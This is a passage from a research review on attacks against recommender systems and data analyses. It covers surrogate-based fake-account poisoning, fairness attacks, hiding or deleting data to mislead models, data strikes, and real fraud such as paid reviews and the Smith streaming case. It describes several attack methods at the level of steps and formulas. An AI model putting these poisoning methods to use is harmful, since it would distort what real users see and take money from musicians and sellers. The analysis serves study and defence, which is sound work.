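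The fake users chose popular and obscure venues in about the same proportions as real people. Their vectors looked ordinary in the kind of model the attacker had used to design them, but were suspiciously close together in Mult-VAE. An operator could look for groups of similar accounts in several models, and an attacker would then have to disguise the accounts in all of those models.

### Attacking from outside

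A real attacker rarely knows a site's algorithm or has its data. With a surrogate model, the attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but still needs the interaction data. Tang and colleagues consider this realistic because reviews on Amazon and followers on Twitter are public. Many recommenders, though, learn from clicks, plays and purchases, which outsiders usually can't see.

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tried to do without both. Their attacker visits the site as an ordinary user and records what it recommends. On a site like Amazon, which lists related products beside each product, a program starts from a random product and repeatedly follows one of the recommendations. The probability of following the kth recommendation is proportional to $e^{-\lambda k}$. With five recommendations and λ at 0.5, the program follows the first 43% of the time and the fifth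 6%. On a site like MovieLens, which recommends films from a user's own history, the attacker opens accounts, rates films at random and saves the resulting recommendations.

The attacker trains a surrogate on these records to estimate how closely the site relates any two items. The attacker then computes the fake actions that work best against the surrogate and performs them on the site. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected samples from several live websites to check the surrogate, but for ethical reasons they ran the attacks only on stored datasets. They report success on nine datasets and against nine algorithms.

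They also report that their attack outperformed older white-box attacks designed with knowledge of the algorithm and the data. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so this suggests the older attacks were far from optimal. The sampling requires page visits or new accounts, and the operator can see both.

Sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones, let an attacker easily generate training data. The attacker submits an invented history, adds one of the recommended items to it and submits it again, recording the recommendations each time. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) showed that an attacker can use this data to train a copy of the recommender, without any of the original training data, and then use the copy to prepare attacks. Other researchers have since used language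 models to help with the copying.

*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) described a way to copy a target recommender more faithfully. The target returns a ranked list without scores, and earlier copies learned only the order. The new copies also learn to give each place a share of attention that falls gradually down the list, with the first place getting about 1.6 times as much as the tenth. On MovieLens, copies of three sequential models gave the same top recommendation as the original 41% to 60% of the time, compared with 34% to 57% for the 2021 method.

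Zhang, Li and colleagues then used the copies to choose items to add to existing users' histories, ten per user on MovieLens and two on datasets from Steam and Amazon. They report success rates of 93% to 98%, although the rates in a separate MovieLens experiment in the same study were about 90% for one model and 82% to 84% for another. These rates are not comparable with those for fake accounts, because this attack, known as profile pollution, changes what a user sees by altering that user's own history, without retraining the model. The attacker still has to get items into other people's histories.

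The new method is supposed to be stealthy because it favours items that people often view with the target. The attacker therefore needs records of which items people view together. The evidence for stealth is one MovieLens user. The older method put the target film into that user's history three times, and the new one put it in twice.

### Fake data that work on unseen models

Fake users designed on a surrogate may fit that surrogate too closely and do little to other systems. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tried to prevent this by designing them against a slightly altered surrogate, chosen to make the attack work as badly as possible:

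$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(R_{\theta^*+\Delta})$$

After each round of training, the program moves the surrogate's parameters a short distance ε in the direction that most increases the attack's loss, then improves the fake data against the shifted surrogate. If one set of fake profiles has a loss of 1.0 that rises by 10 per unit of movement, and another has a loss of 1.2 that rises by only 2, then with ε at 0.05 their worst losses are 1.5 and 1.3, so the program selects the second set. Moving the parameters takes little extra time.

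Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how poorly the attack can perform against an unknown system, provided that system's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. This is a strong assumption. Rotating all the user and item vectors in a matrix factorisation together leaves every product unchanged, so even two copies of the same model can make identical predictions from very different vectors. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

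In these tests, the attacker knew all the real interactions but not the target's algorithm, so it used matrix factorisation as a surrogate. It added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. The table gives the percentage of real users who had at least one of five target items among their 20 recommendations. LightGCN is a recommender that passes information along the links between users and items. The last column gives the difference between no attack and the new method as a number of people.

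| Dataset and fake users | Recommender | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the new step | Real users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 60 | Matrix factorisation | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 | About 100 |
| MovieLens, 60 | LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 | About 135 |
| Gowalla, 131 | Matrix factorisation | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.42 | About 30 |
| Gowalla, 131 | LightGCN | 0.99 | 1.65 | 2.13 | About 150 |
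| Amazon books, 526 | Matrix factorisation | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.193 | About 17 |
| Amazon books, 526 | LightGCN | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.188 | About 16 |

As intended, the new step helped more against LightGCN than against the model the attacker had used as the surrogate. It also improved four other attacks. For another recommender, BPR, Xie and colleagues report a 48% gain over no attack on MovieLens. The gain over Tang and colleagues' attack is 30%. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For one recommender, the MovieLens hit rate without any attack is 1.52% in one set of results and 2.42% in another, although only the attacker's surrogate differs between them.

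In the Amazon rows, an attacker with 526 fake accounts and about 30,000 fake interactions reached only 16 or 17 more people. That dataset has 92,000 books, compared with 3,200 films on MovieLens, so each target competes with far more items for the 20 places. Real shops have even larger catalogues, so an attack that looks strong on MovieLens may achieve very little there, at least for items chosen at random.

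Xie and colleagues tried three defences, a principal-component detector and two kinds of robust training. Against their attack on LightGCN, the best of these reduced the share of users who saw a target item in their top ten from 2.59% to 2.16%. The attack's fake users were scattered among the real ones, whereas those from Tang and colleagues' attack formed tight groups. All three defences use only recorded interactions. A real service also has records of when its users opened their accounts, which devices they use and whether they have ever paid for anything. These records may reveal fake users who look real in the user-item matrix, for example if they all registered on the same afternoon.

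These experiments also retrain the target offline, from scratch, on one fixed mixture of real and fake data. A working service keeps receiving data from real users, which may dilute the fakes. It also retrains on how people respond to its recommendations, and this feedback loop may amplify the attack. The effect measured offline could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect on a real service.

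### Making recommendations less fair

An attacker can also target particular groups of people. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues promoted films to women on MovieLens while trying not to promote them to men. This is much like a segment attack, but the attacker doesn't need to guess what the audience likes. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, June 2026) described an attacker who has nothing to promote and wants the system to serve one group worse than another. A competitor might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get it into legal trouble.

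Wang and Ge define unfairness as the absolute difference between the average quality of men's and women's recommendations. Their program builds fake users by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. It picks each profile's items one at a time and then gives the profile a gender. At intervals, it retrains a surrogate model on the profiles made so far. The program's reward is the size of the gap in recommendation quality.

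The false gender matters because some recommenders are trained for fairness by keeping their errors about equal for men and women. Suppose the average error is 0.45 for men and 0.50 for 220 real women. If the attacker adds 60 fake women whose histories are easy to predict, with an error of 0.25, the average for everyone recorded as a woman falls to about 0.45. The system now appears fair, so the fairness training does nothing to reduce the error for the real women.

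The attacker did not know the target's algorithm but had its training data. Wang and Ge added 180 fake users (3%) to MovieLens and 60 (10%) to a dataset of 587 listeners from the music service Last.fm. The table shows F1 scores for the top 50 recommendations. F1 combines the share of recommendations that suit the user with the share of all suitable items that were recommended, and a perfect score is 100.

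| Dataset | Recommender | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | NCF | 3.00 → 3.14 | 2.91 → 2.91 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 3.48 → 3.43 | 3.16 → 3.00 | 0.32 → 0.43 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN, trained for fairness | 3.41 → 3.41 | 3.11 → 3.05 | 0.30 → 0.36 |
| Last.fm | NCF | 16.06 → 16.17 | 14.06 → 13.46 | 2.00 → 2.71 |
| Last.fm | LightGCN | 15.95 → 15.13 | 13.63 → 12.52 | 2.31 → 2.61 |
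| Last.fm | LightGCN, trained for fairness | 15.02 → 14.06 | 14.09 → 11.57 | 0.93 → 2.49 |

The gap between men's and women's scores widened every time, but not always because women got worse recommendations. With NCF on MovieLens, men's score improved while women's stayed the same. The clearest harm came with the fairness-trained LightGCN on Last.fm, where women's score fell by 18%. The attacker had one fake account for every ten real users on that dataset, a ratio few attackers could manage on a large service. However, Wang and Ge found that 20 fake users harmed NCF on Last.fm more than larger numbers did.

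Wang and Ge also report results for a quality measure that gives more credit for good items near the top of the list. On this measure, the gap in fairness-trained systems grew by 1,260% on average. Nearly all of that growth comes from the two Last.fm systems, whose gaps started close to zero and rose from 0.05 to 1.25 points out of 100 and from 0.13 to 3.41. The MovieLens gaps changed by a few hundredths of a point, and the results have no error margins, so some of those changes may be due to chance.

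Tang and colleagues' attack, adapted to the same purpose, was less reliable than the new method. It did more damage on one measure for NCF on Last.fm, but it narrowed LightGCN's F1 gap there from 2.31 to 1.90. An operator would find any of these attacks hard to tell from ordinary bias, because men make up 72% of the MovieLens users and both recommenders already served them slightly better before anyone added a fake account.

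## Withholding data as an attack, 2018–2026

The attacks described so far add false records or alter genuine ones. An attacker can also mislead a system whose records are all accurate by influencing which ones it receives. Honest users introduce a similar bias by accident when they rate mostly what they like, and an operator who knows each rating's propensity (the probability that it is recorded) can correct for that. An attacker can choose which records are missing so that the operator's usual correction fails.

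### More true ratings, worse predictions

*Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) studies matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from some of its entries. Many recommenders do this by matrix factorisation. The usual proofs that it works assume that every entry has the same chance p of being observed. Cheng and Ge added an adversary who acts after each entry has been revealed with probability p. The adversary sees the whole true table and may reveal more of its entries, but can't hide or falsify any. Theorists call this adversary semi-random because only some of the data is revealed at random.

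One way to complete the table survives this easily:

$$\min_M\ \lVert M\rVert_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_{ij}=M^{\star}_{ij}\ \text{for every observed entry}$$

Here $M^{\star}$ is the true table, and $\lVert M\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, which tends to be small for tables that a few underlying patterns can explain. An extra true entry adds a constraint that the true table already satisfies, so it can only rule out other tables. If the true table had the smallest norm before, it still does. The problem is also convex, so a method that improves its answer step by step can't get stuck on a bad one.

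The convex method is slow, however. It takes at least about $d^{3.5}$ steps for a table with d rows and d columns, or $10^{14}$ when d is 10,000. Most practical systems use matrix factorisation instead. Its training problem is not convex, so training can stop at a local minimum, a solution that any small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists.

Cheng and Ge construct such a trap, which can be illustrated with films. Suppose every user likes every film, so every entry in the table is 1. The system then needs only one number for each user and one for each film, which it multiplies to predict a rating. The adversary splits the users and films into halves, A and B, and makes ratings within each half appear about 9.5 times as often as ratings across the halves. If training reaches a point where every user and film in A has the number 0.9 and every one in B has −0.9, the system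 predicts 0.81 within each half, which is nearly right, and −0.81 across the halves, which is badly wrong.

With weights of 9.5 for ratings within the halves and 1 for ratings across them, the squared error at this point is about 7.2. To reach the right answer, the numbers in one half have to change sign. On the way they pass through zero, where the error is at least 11.5, so a method that only ever lowers the error never reaches the right answer. If all ratings appeared equally often, moving B's numbers from −0.9 to zero would reduce the error from 6.6 to 3.0, and training would continue to the right answer.

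Many programs choose their starting point with a singular value decomposition, which extracts the strongest patterns from the observed entries, but this doesn't always help. In another of Cheng and Ge's examples, the true table has two underlying patterns and the adversary makes some entries appear twice as often as others. The decomposition finds one of the true patterns, but the other pattern it finds comes only from the choice of revealed entries.

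Weighting ratings by how many each user has given or each film has received doesn't help either, because these counts are equal in both examples. Cheng and Ge's repair treats each observed rating as a link between a user and an item. Random links spread evenly, while the adversary's extra links form dense clumps. Their algorithm searches for weights that make the network resemble one in which every user is linked to every item, as measured by the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. Such weights must exist, because giving the random links a weight of one and the adversary's links a weight of zero would work. The algorithm doesn't have to distinguish the two kinds of link, however. In the film example, dividing the weight of ratings within the halves by 9.5 would be enough. After this step, which takes time nearly proportional to the number of ratings, every local minimum is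 close to the true table.

The proof requires ratings without noise, and the data and time it needs grow quickly with the desired accuracy. In 2024, Kelner, Li and colleagues, in *Semi-Random Matrix Completion via Flow-Based Adaptive Reweighting*, removed both limits with a method that recalculates the weights at every step. They believe theirs is the first guarantee for noisy ratings against this adversary, even counting the convex method. With noise, the true table no longer matches every revealed rating exactly, and the adversary can reveal the entries with the largest errors. Noise matters for recommenders because people who rate a film twice often give it different ratings. But Kelner and colleagues assume the adversary can't see which entries were revealed at random, and they present the method as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. Gao, Chen and Cheng, in *Semi-Random Noisy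 and One-Bit Matrix Completion via Nonconvex Optimization*, extended the 2018 repair to noisy ratings and to yes-or-no data.

All these guarantees require every entry to have some chance of being observed. *Weighted matrix completion from non-random, non-uniform sampling patterns* (2019) gives the extreme case in which only the left half of a table is observed, so no method can recover the right half. An attacker who can hide entries is therefore more dangerous than one who can only reveal them.

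### Hiding values from an analyst

In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) studied an attack they call adversarial missingness, in which the attacker can hide data but not change it. The attack is suited to cases where sensors digitally sign their measurements, so a dishonest data provider can't forge a record but can still leave parts of it out.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 homes, and an attacker wants area income to look unrelated to house prices. The attacker hides the income figure for 25 of the 30 expensive homes in high-income areas and changes nothing else.

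| Homes | Expensive | Cheap | Share expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income areas, all homes | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Low-income areas, all homes | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| High-income areas, income shown | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Low-income areas, income shown | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The attacker can derive the rule for hiding from a false picture of the world. If p(x) is the true probability of a record x, and q(x) its probability in the false picture, the attacker shows the record with probability

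$$\frac{q(x)/p(x)}{\max_{x'}\,q(x')/p(x')}$$

The visible records then look like a random sample from the false picture. In the example, the rule hides five in six of the expensive homes in high-income areas and no others. Koyuncu and colleagues used a version of this rule against programs that infer which variables cause which. They prove that the false causal structure becomes a best explanation of the visible data if the program treats the gaps as missing at random and the false picture changes only the relationships the attacker wants to change. The rule can hide a lot of data, so they also trained a neural network to find rules that hide less.

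*Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) examines several common methods for handling missing data, all of which fail on the 100 homes.

**Dropping incomplete rows** leaves 75 homes, a third of them expensive in both kinds of area. In general, this remedy reweights the data:

$$\mathbb E\big[J(Z;\theta)\mid R=1\big]\ \propto\ \mathbb E\big[P(R=1\mid Z)\,J(Z;\theta)\big]$$

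Here J measures how well a model θ fits a record Z, and R = 1 means the record is complete. Each record counts in proportion to its chance of being complete. An analyst could undo this weighting by dividing by those chances, but only the attacker knows them.

**Filling gaps with the average** keeps all 100 homes. If high income is 1 and low income is 0, the average of the visible figures is 15/75, or 0.2, so 25 expensive homes receive an income of 0.2. Points at the average income don't affect the slope of a fitted line, so the line stays flat. Dropping rows lowers the share of expensive homes from 50% to 33%, which someone might notice, but filling gaps leaves the prices unchanged.

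**Predicting the missing values from other columns** relies on the same distorted rows. Among the visible homes, 20% of the expensive ones and 20% of the cheap ones are in high-income areas, so the prediction for every gap is again 0.2. The filled-in values repeat the false lack of a relationship between price and area income.

### What the attack did to real data

The 2024 attack assumes that the attacker has the whole dataset and knows the analyst's method. Like the programs that design fake users, it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem simulates the analyst's method, and the outer one trains a neural network to decide which values to hide, with a penalty for hiding too many. To avoid suspicion, the attacker tries to lead the analyst to the model that predicts best without the chosen variable.

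In an illustration with two variables and two classes, Koyuncu and colleagues hid the value of one variable in 8.4% of the samples from an analyst who filled gaps with the average. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, but that variable, a real predictor, now had a p-value of 0.688. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least that far from zero if the variable had no effect, and analysts usually call a variable relevant only if its p-value is below 0.05.

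They then attacked four standard datasets. In the Californian house price dataset, they tried to make median income look irrelevant. The table shows when that worked. MICE is a widely used program that fills the gaps in each column using the other columns and repeats the process several times.

| Analyst's method | Attack built for filling with averages | Attack built for dropping rows | Attack built for predicted values |
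|---|---|---|---|
| Fills gaps with the average | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Drops incomplete rows | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| Predicts missing values | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| Uses MICE | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Hiding the same number of values at random did not work on any dataset. The attack designed for cases where incomplete rows are dropped had to hide 40.2% of the income figures, and an analyst might well distrust a column with that many gaps. The other attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target column. MICE was the most resistant method overall, but attacks still succeeded against it on data about German borrowers and diabetes patients.

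Koyuncu and colleagues also tested defences based on data valuation, which score each record by how much it helps a model on a clean dataset and discard the lowest scorers. On the wine-quality data, a method called LAVA failed even after discarding half the records. On the housing data, another method, KNN-Shapley, made income significant again after discarding 30% of the records, but the fitted model was still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. Researchers designed these defences to find inserted harmful records, but in this attack every record is genuine apart from the values the analyst filled in.

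These experiments cover causal structure learning and regression, not clustering or recommendation. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that their framework also covers unsupervised learning, but there seems to be no published test on clustering with filled-in values. A small calculation suggests that one would be worthwhile. In the earlier bridge-point example, adding a point at 3.5 merged a cluster at 0, 1 and 2 with another at 5, 6 and 7. If an attacker instead hides the 0 and the 7, the remaining values average 3.5, and an analyst who fills both gaps with that average creates two bridge points.

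### Leaving out whole records

An attacker may find it easier to remove whole records than single values. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether deleting some of a classifier's training data could make it mislabel one chosen example. The simplest method deletes the nearest training examples that don't have the label the attacker wants. The tests deleted at most the square root of the number of examples, or 100 out of 10,000. When the attacker knew the classifier, the attack usually worked at least 80% of the time, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A filter that looks for suspicious records can't detect this attack, because it only deletes records. However, these tests used labelled data.

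Researchers have tested deletion on recommenders, though mostly to measure stability. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) trained each of four sequential recommenders twice, once on all the data and once with a single random interaction missing, with all other randomness removed from training. The missing interaction drastically changed every user's ranked list, but average accuracy barely moved, with one model's score going from 0.8250 to 0.8241. The paper also introduces CASPER, a method that picks the interaction with the most later interactions depending on it. Changing that interaction disrupted the lists more, especially for users who already got poor recommendations. These results are evidence of instability, but they don't show that an attacker could control the rankings. Training can amplify any tiny difference,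 and reshuffling everyone's list doesn't necessarily move a chosen item up.

Deletion can also make recommendations less fair. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (2024) tested recommenders that treat users and items as a network. Deleting links usually widened the gap between groups, while adding links sometimes widened and sometimes narrowed it.

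Chatbot Arena is a ranking of language models based on user preferences rather than a recommender. Its users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, the model that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker one. Such losses count heavily against a model, so an attacker would want to remove those votes.

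### Data strikes

Users can also withhold data on purpose. In a data strike, people put pressure on a company by deleting their data or refusing to supply more. *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) lists leaving the platform and using privacy tools as examples.

 Strikers can go on using the service, whereas people who join a boycott stop using it altogether.

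In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated both on MovieLens ratings. Strikers deleted their accounts and used the site as guests, who see films ranked by average rating. Everyone else got recommendations from a matrix factorisation model trained without the strikers' data. The researchers measured quality using the films each user had rated in the test data. If a user had given eight of them four or more stars, for example, the researchers counted how many of those eight were among the model's top eight.

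With everyone's data, the model found 77.4% of these well-liked films. Ranking by average rating found about 76%, so personalisation added only 1.4 percentage points. The table shows how much of that gain disappeared when 30% of users went on strike.

| | Smaller dataset (1 million ratings) | Larger dataset (20 million ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
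| Benefit lost, users not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the smaller dataset, a strike by 37.5% of users reduced quality to that of an item-based method from 1999. On the larger one, a strike by 30% of users caused a loss of 37 points, but roughly 30 of those came from the strikers giving up all personalisation. The other users lost a quarter of the benefit only when 77% of users had joined the strike. A large dataset contains many people with similar tastes, so the model can learn the same patterns from those who stay.

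A boycott lowered this measure far more than a strike did. When 30% of users left the smaller site, the share of well-liked films found fell to 53.9%, mainly because users who left count as finding none. Vincent and colleagues argue that the small losses from a strike could still be expensive, since Netflix has credited personalisation with large gains in viewing. The simulation can't test this, because it uses old ratings and doesn't model how viewers would react.

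Recruiting 30% of users would also be hard. Quartz, in *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, put that share of Netflix's users at about 55 million people. Vincent and colleagues call 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers had chosen or avoided products for political reasons, but joining a particular strike is a much narrower commitment.

A smaller strike can affect people who share the strikers' tastes more than it affects others. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the system found 0.24% fewer well-liked films for the other horror fans and 0.03% fewer for everyone else. When half of the women went on strike, it found 0.38% fewer for the other women and 0.09% fewer for men. This might drive a particular audience to a competitor, but it also means that strikers mostly harm people like themselves. The effects are small, and a strike by half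 of the artists even slightly improved recommendations for the other artists.

Users can also try to influence a company by giving their data to a competitor, as Vincent and Hecht proposed in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* This could improve the competitor's recommendations even if the original company has enough data to withstand a strike.

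## Manipulated behaviour data on real platforms, 2002–2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from stored data, where researchers can train a recommender with and without the fake records and compare the results. On a live service, outsiders see only the recommendations. They may notice something odd but be unable to tell what caused it, or know that someone sold fake activity but not whether it changed what anyone else saw.

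### An evangelist's book and a sex manual

In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a book by the televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for men among the related products. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a program compiled the list, headed "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items", from what visitors had looked at and bought. Amazon removed the link by hand. A blog post of 7 December, *Just How Personal Can You Get?* (2002), credits the technology news site The Register with spotting the link.

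Amazon told the news site CNET that hundreds of customers visiting both items had not produced the link. Pranksters are the most likely explanation, and a few might have been enough for a book with few visitors. There is good evidence that the recommendation appeared, but much weaker evidence of what caused it, because the visit counts never became public. Once the story spread, curious readers who clicked from one book to the other would also have strengthened the link.

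In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai demonstrated this kind of manipulation on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. A co-visitation is a record that the same visitor looked at two items, and they calculated how an attacker should divide a limited number of fake ones among items. This is better evidence than the Robertson incident because the researchers knew which visits were fake. However, the tests are almost ten years old, and a list of related items is easier to influence than a feed that also depends on each user's own history. Few researchers have repeated such tests, partly because they affect real customers.

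### Paid reviews on Amazon

Sellers have a stronger motive than pranksters to manipulate reviews. To identify sellers who buy reviews, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, monitored the places where sellers recruit reviewers, mainly large private Facebook groups. They recorded by hand which products the sellers wanted reviewed, then tracked those products' ratings, reviews, sales rank, advertising and prices on Amazon. Because the sellers' requests identify the products, this method doesn't depend on recognising fake reviews, but it misses sellers who recruit elsewhere.

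Many kinds of products appeared in the groups, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived increase in a product's average rating and number of reviews.

Changes in sales are harder to interpret, because a seller who buys reviews may also advertise more or cut the price that week. To separate these effects, He and colleagues used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy that altered the ratings of these products for reasons unrelated to any seller's plans. They concluded that rating manipulation has a large causal effect on sales.

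It is less clear how much of that effect came through Amazon's algorithms. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) note in an article for managers, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*, that Amazon uses product ratings in its search ranking. Fake reviews could therefore raise sales by persuading shoppers, by moving the product up the search results, or both. Paid reviewers also commonly buy the product and get their money back from the seller. This leaves a real purchase record, which a recommender that learns from purchases would count even if Amazon later deleted the review.

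### Artificial music streams

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment, is the most detailed public account of fake listening. Prosecutors alleged that Smith, a musician, used automated accounts to play songs he owned on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music between 2017 and 2024. These services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it among musicians and songwriters according to how often their work is played, so each fake play takes money from the others.

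In an October 2017 email, Smith counted 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. He estimated that each play would earn half a cent, or about $3,300 a day in total. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts. In February 2024 he boasted of more than four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

Too many plays of one song would have attracted attention, so Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and spread the plays among them. A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each, a substantial number for an unknown song and far more than the couple of plays each suggested in the indictment.

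These plays might have led a recommender to group Smith's songs together, since the same accounts played them. It would have been less likely to recommend the songs to real listeners who had never played any of them. Smith didn't need those recommendations, because he earned royalties from the fake plays themselves. A promotion attack, by contrast, concentrates on one target and succeeds only if real people see that target. The indictment alleges lost royalties and doesn't mention any change in recommendations.

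One of Smith's distributors warned him about suspicious plays in March 2018 and planned to remove his music that October. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. But the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters' royalties in the United States, did not stop his payments until 2023. Smith denied wrongdoing each time. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*, agreed to give up more than $8 million. On 6 October, the US Department of Justice announced his 18-month prison sentence in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

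Streaming services publish very different estimates of fraud. Deezer put it at about 8% of all its streams in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* (2026). Apple Music withheld payment for as many as two billion streams that year, which the music distributor RouteNote reports was less than 0.5% of listening. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in fraud, because Apple Music has no free version and every fake account costs money, although Smith found it worthwhile to pay for his. The two companies may also define fraud differently or detect different shares of it.

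AI-generated music accounts for only part of the fraud. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a Deezer announcement from October 2026, that such music made up 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams and that up to 85% of those streams had been fraudulent in 2025. Fake plays of AI tracks were therefore at most about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8%. The other fake plays went to music made by people or music that Deezer had not recognised as AI-generated.

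Some people in the industry think fraudsters target recommenders. The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes AI songs as designed to trigger algorithmic recommendations, but does not measure how often they succeed. Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations, whether or not anyone has faked plays for it. It also excludes any fake plays it detects from royalty payments. This protects other musicians' income, but protects the recommender only if Deezer also leaves those plays out of the training data.

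### Bought followers and views

Fake engagement is also sold openly. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes businesses that advertise fake streams as a way for musicians to build a following. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Devumi, a company that had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and more than 32,000 for fake YouTube views. Sales records like these are strong evidence of what customers bought, but not of how the platforms' algorithms handled the fake engagement.

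The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, bought fake engagement to test whether platforms would remove it. *Falling Behind* (2019) reports that the centre spent €300 on about 3,500 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. About four fifths of these were still online four weeks later. The test did not measure whether the fake engagement made posts appear in more people's feeds.

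### Why the true scale is unknown

The NATO researchers could calculate how much the platforms had missed because they knew exactly what they had bought. Platforms usually publish only what they removed, which does not show how much they missed. Apple Music's two billion streams could be 90% of the fakes, for a total of about 2.2 billion, or 10%, for a total of 20 billion. In the second case, the true share of fraudulent listening could be as high as 5%, not far below Deezer's figure.

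Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because removals rise both when fraud increases and when detection improves. Deezer counted 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference averages roughly 118,000 tracks a day for the first eight months of 2026, but Deezer said it received about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January and nearly 90,000 in October. Its total grew faster than its reported uploads, possibly because it found older tracks it had missed or changed how it counts. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large.

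People who know about a detector also adapt to it. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that fake reviews are hard to recognise because their writers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter. The fakes a platform catches are therefore probably cruder than the ones it misses, so it can't safely estimate how many it missed by looking for more like the ones it caught.

Watching the market, as He and colleagues did, avoids this problem but covers only the sellers that researchers can find. Buying fakes and counting how many remain on the platform shows what share it misses from the suppliers tested, though this usually breaks the platform's rules. Neither method measures how the fakes changed recommendations. To measure that, the operator would have to retrain the system without the fake records and compare the recommendation lists, which it can do only for fakes it has already identified.

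### Fans who reorder playlists

Real people can also coordinate to change a recommender. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who want to promote a new song by an artist with little exposure. The fans agree on where to put the song, and each adds it once to an existing playlist without changing anything else.

The position matters because the recommender learns which songs tend to follow which. Suppose one song on a fan's playlist appears on only one other playlist in the dataset. If the fan inserts the new song directly after it, the new song is one of only two that ever follow it. After a hit that appears on 10,000 playlists, the new song would be one of thousands.

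Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this offline. They took a public version of a model that Deezer had deployed to all its users and trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States had made between 2010 and 2017. They measured the gain as amplification:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(\alpha)=\frac{S(\alpha)-S(0)}{\alpha}$$

Here α is the share of playlists the fans control, and S is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations as often as it does in the training playlists. The table gives the average amplification and, in the last column, the value of S it implies.

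| Playlists the fans control | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after a rare song | Test playlists that get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

At best, amplification reached 25, and the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances. The study's introduction gives the figure of 25 for groups with as few as 60 playlists, but its results section gives it for 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists. By the formula, the song would reach 0.15% of test playlists in the first case and 0.6% in the second. For larger groups, placing the song just before popular ones worked better. With 2% of the playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, which puts the song in the recommendations for a fifth of test playlists.

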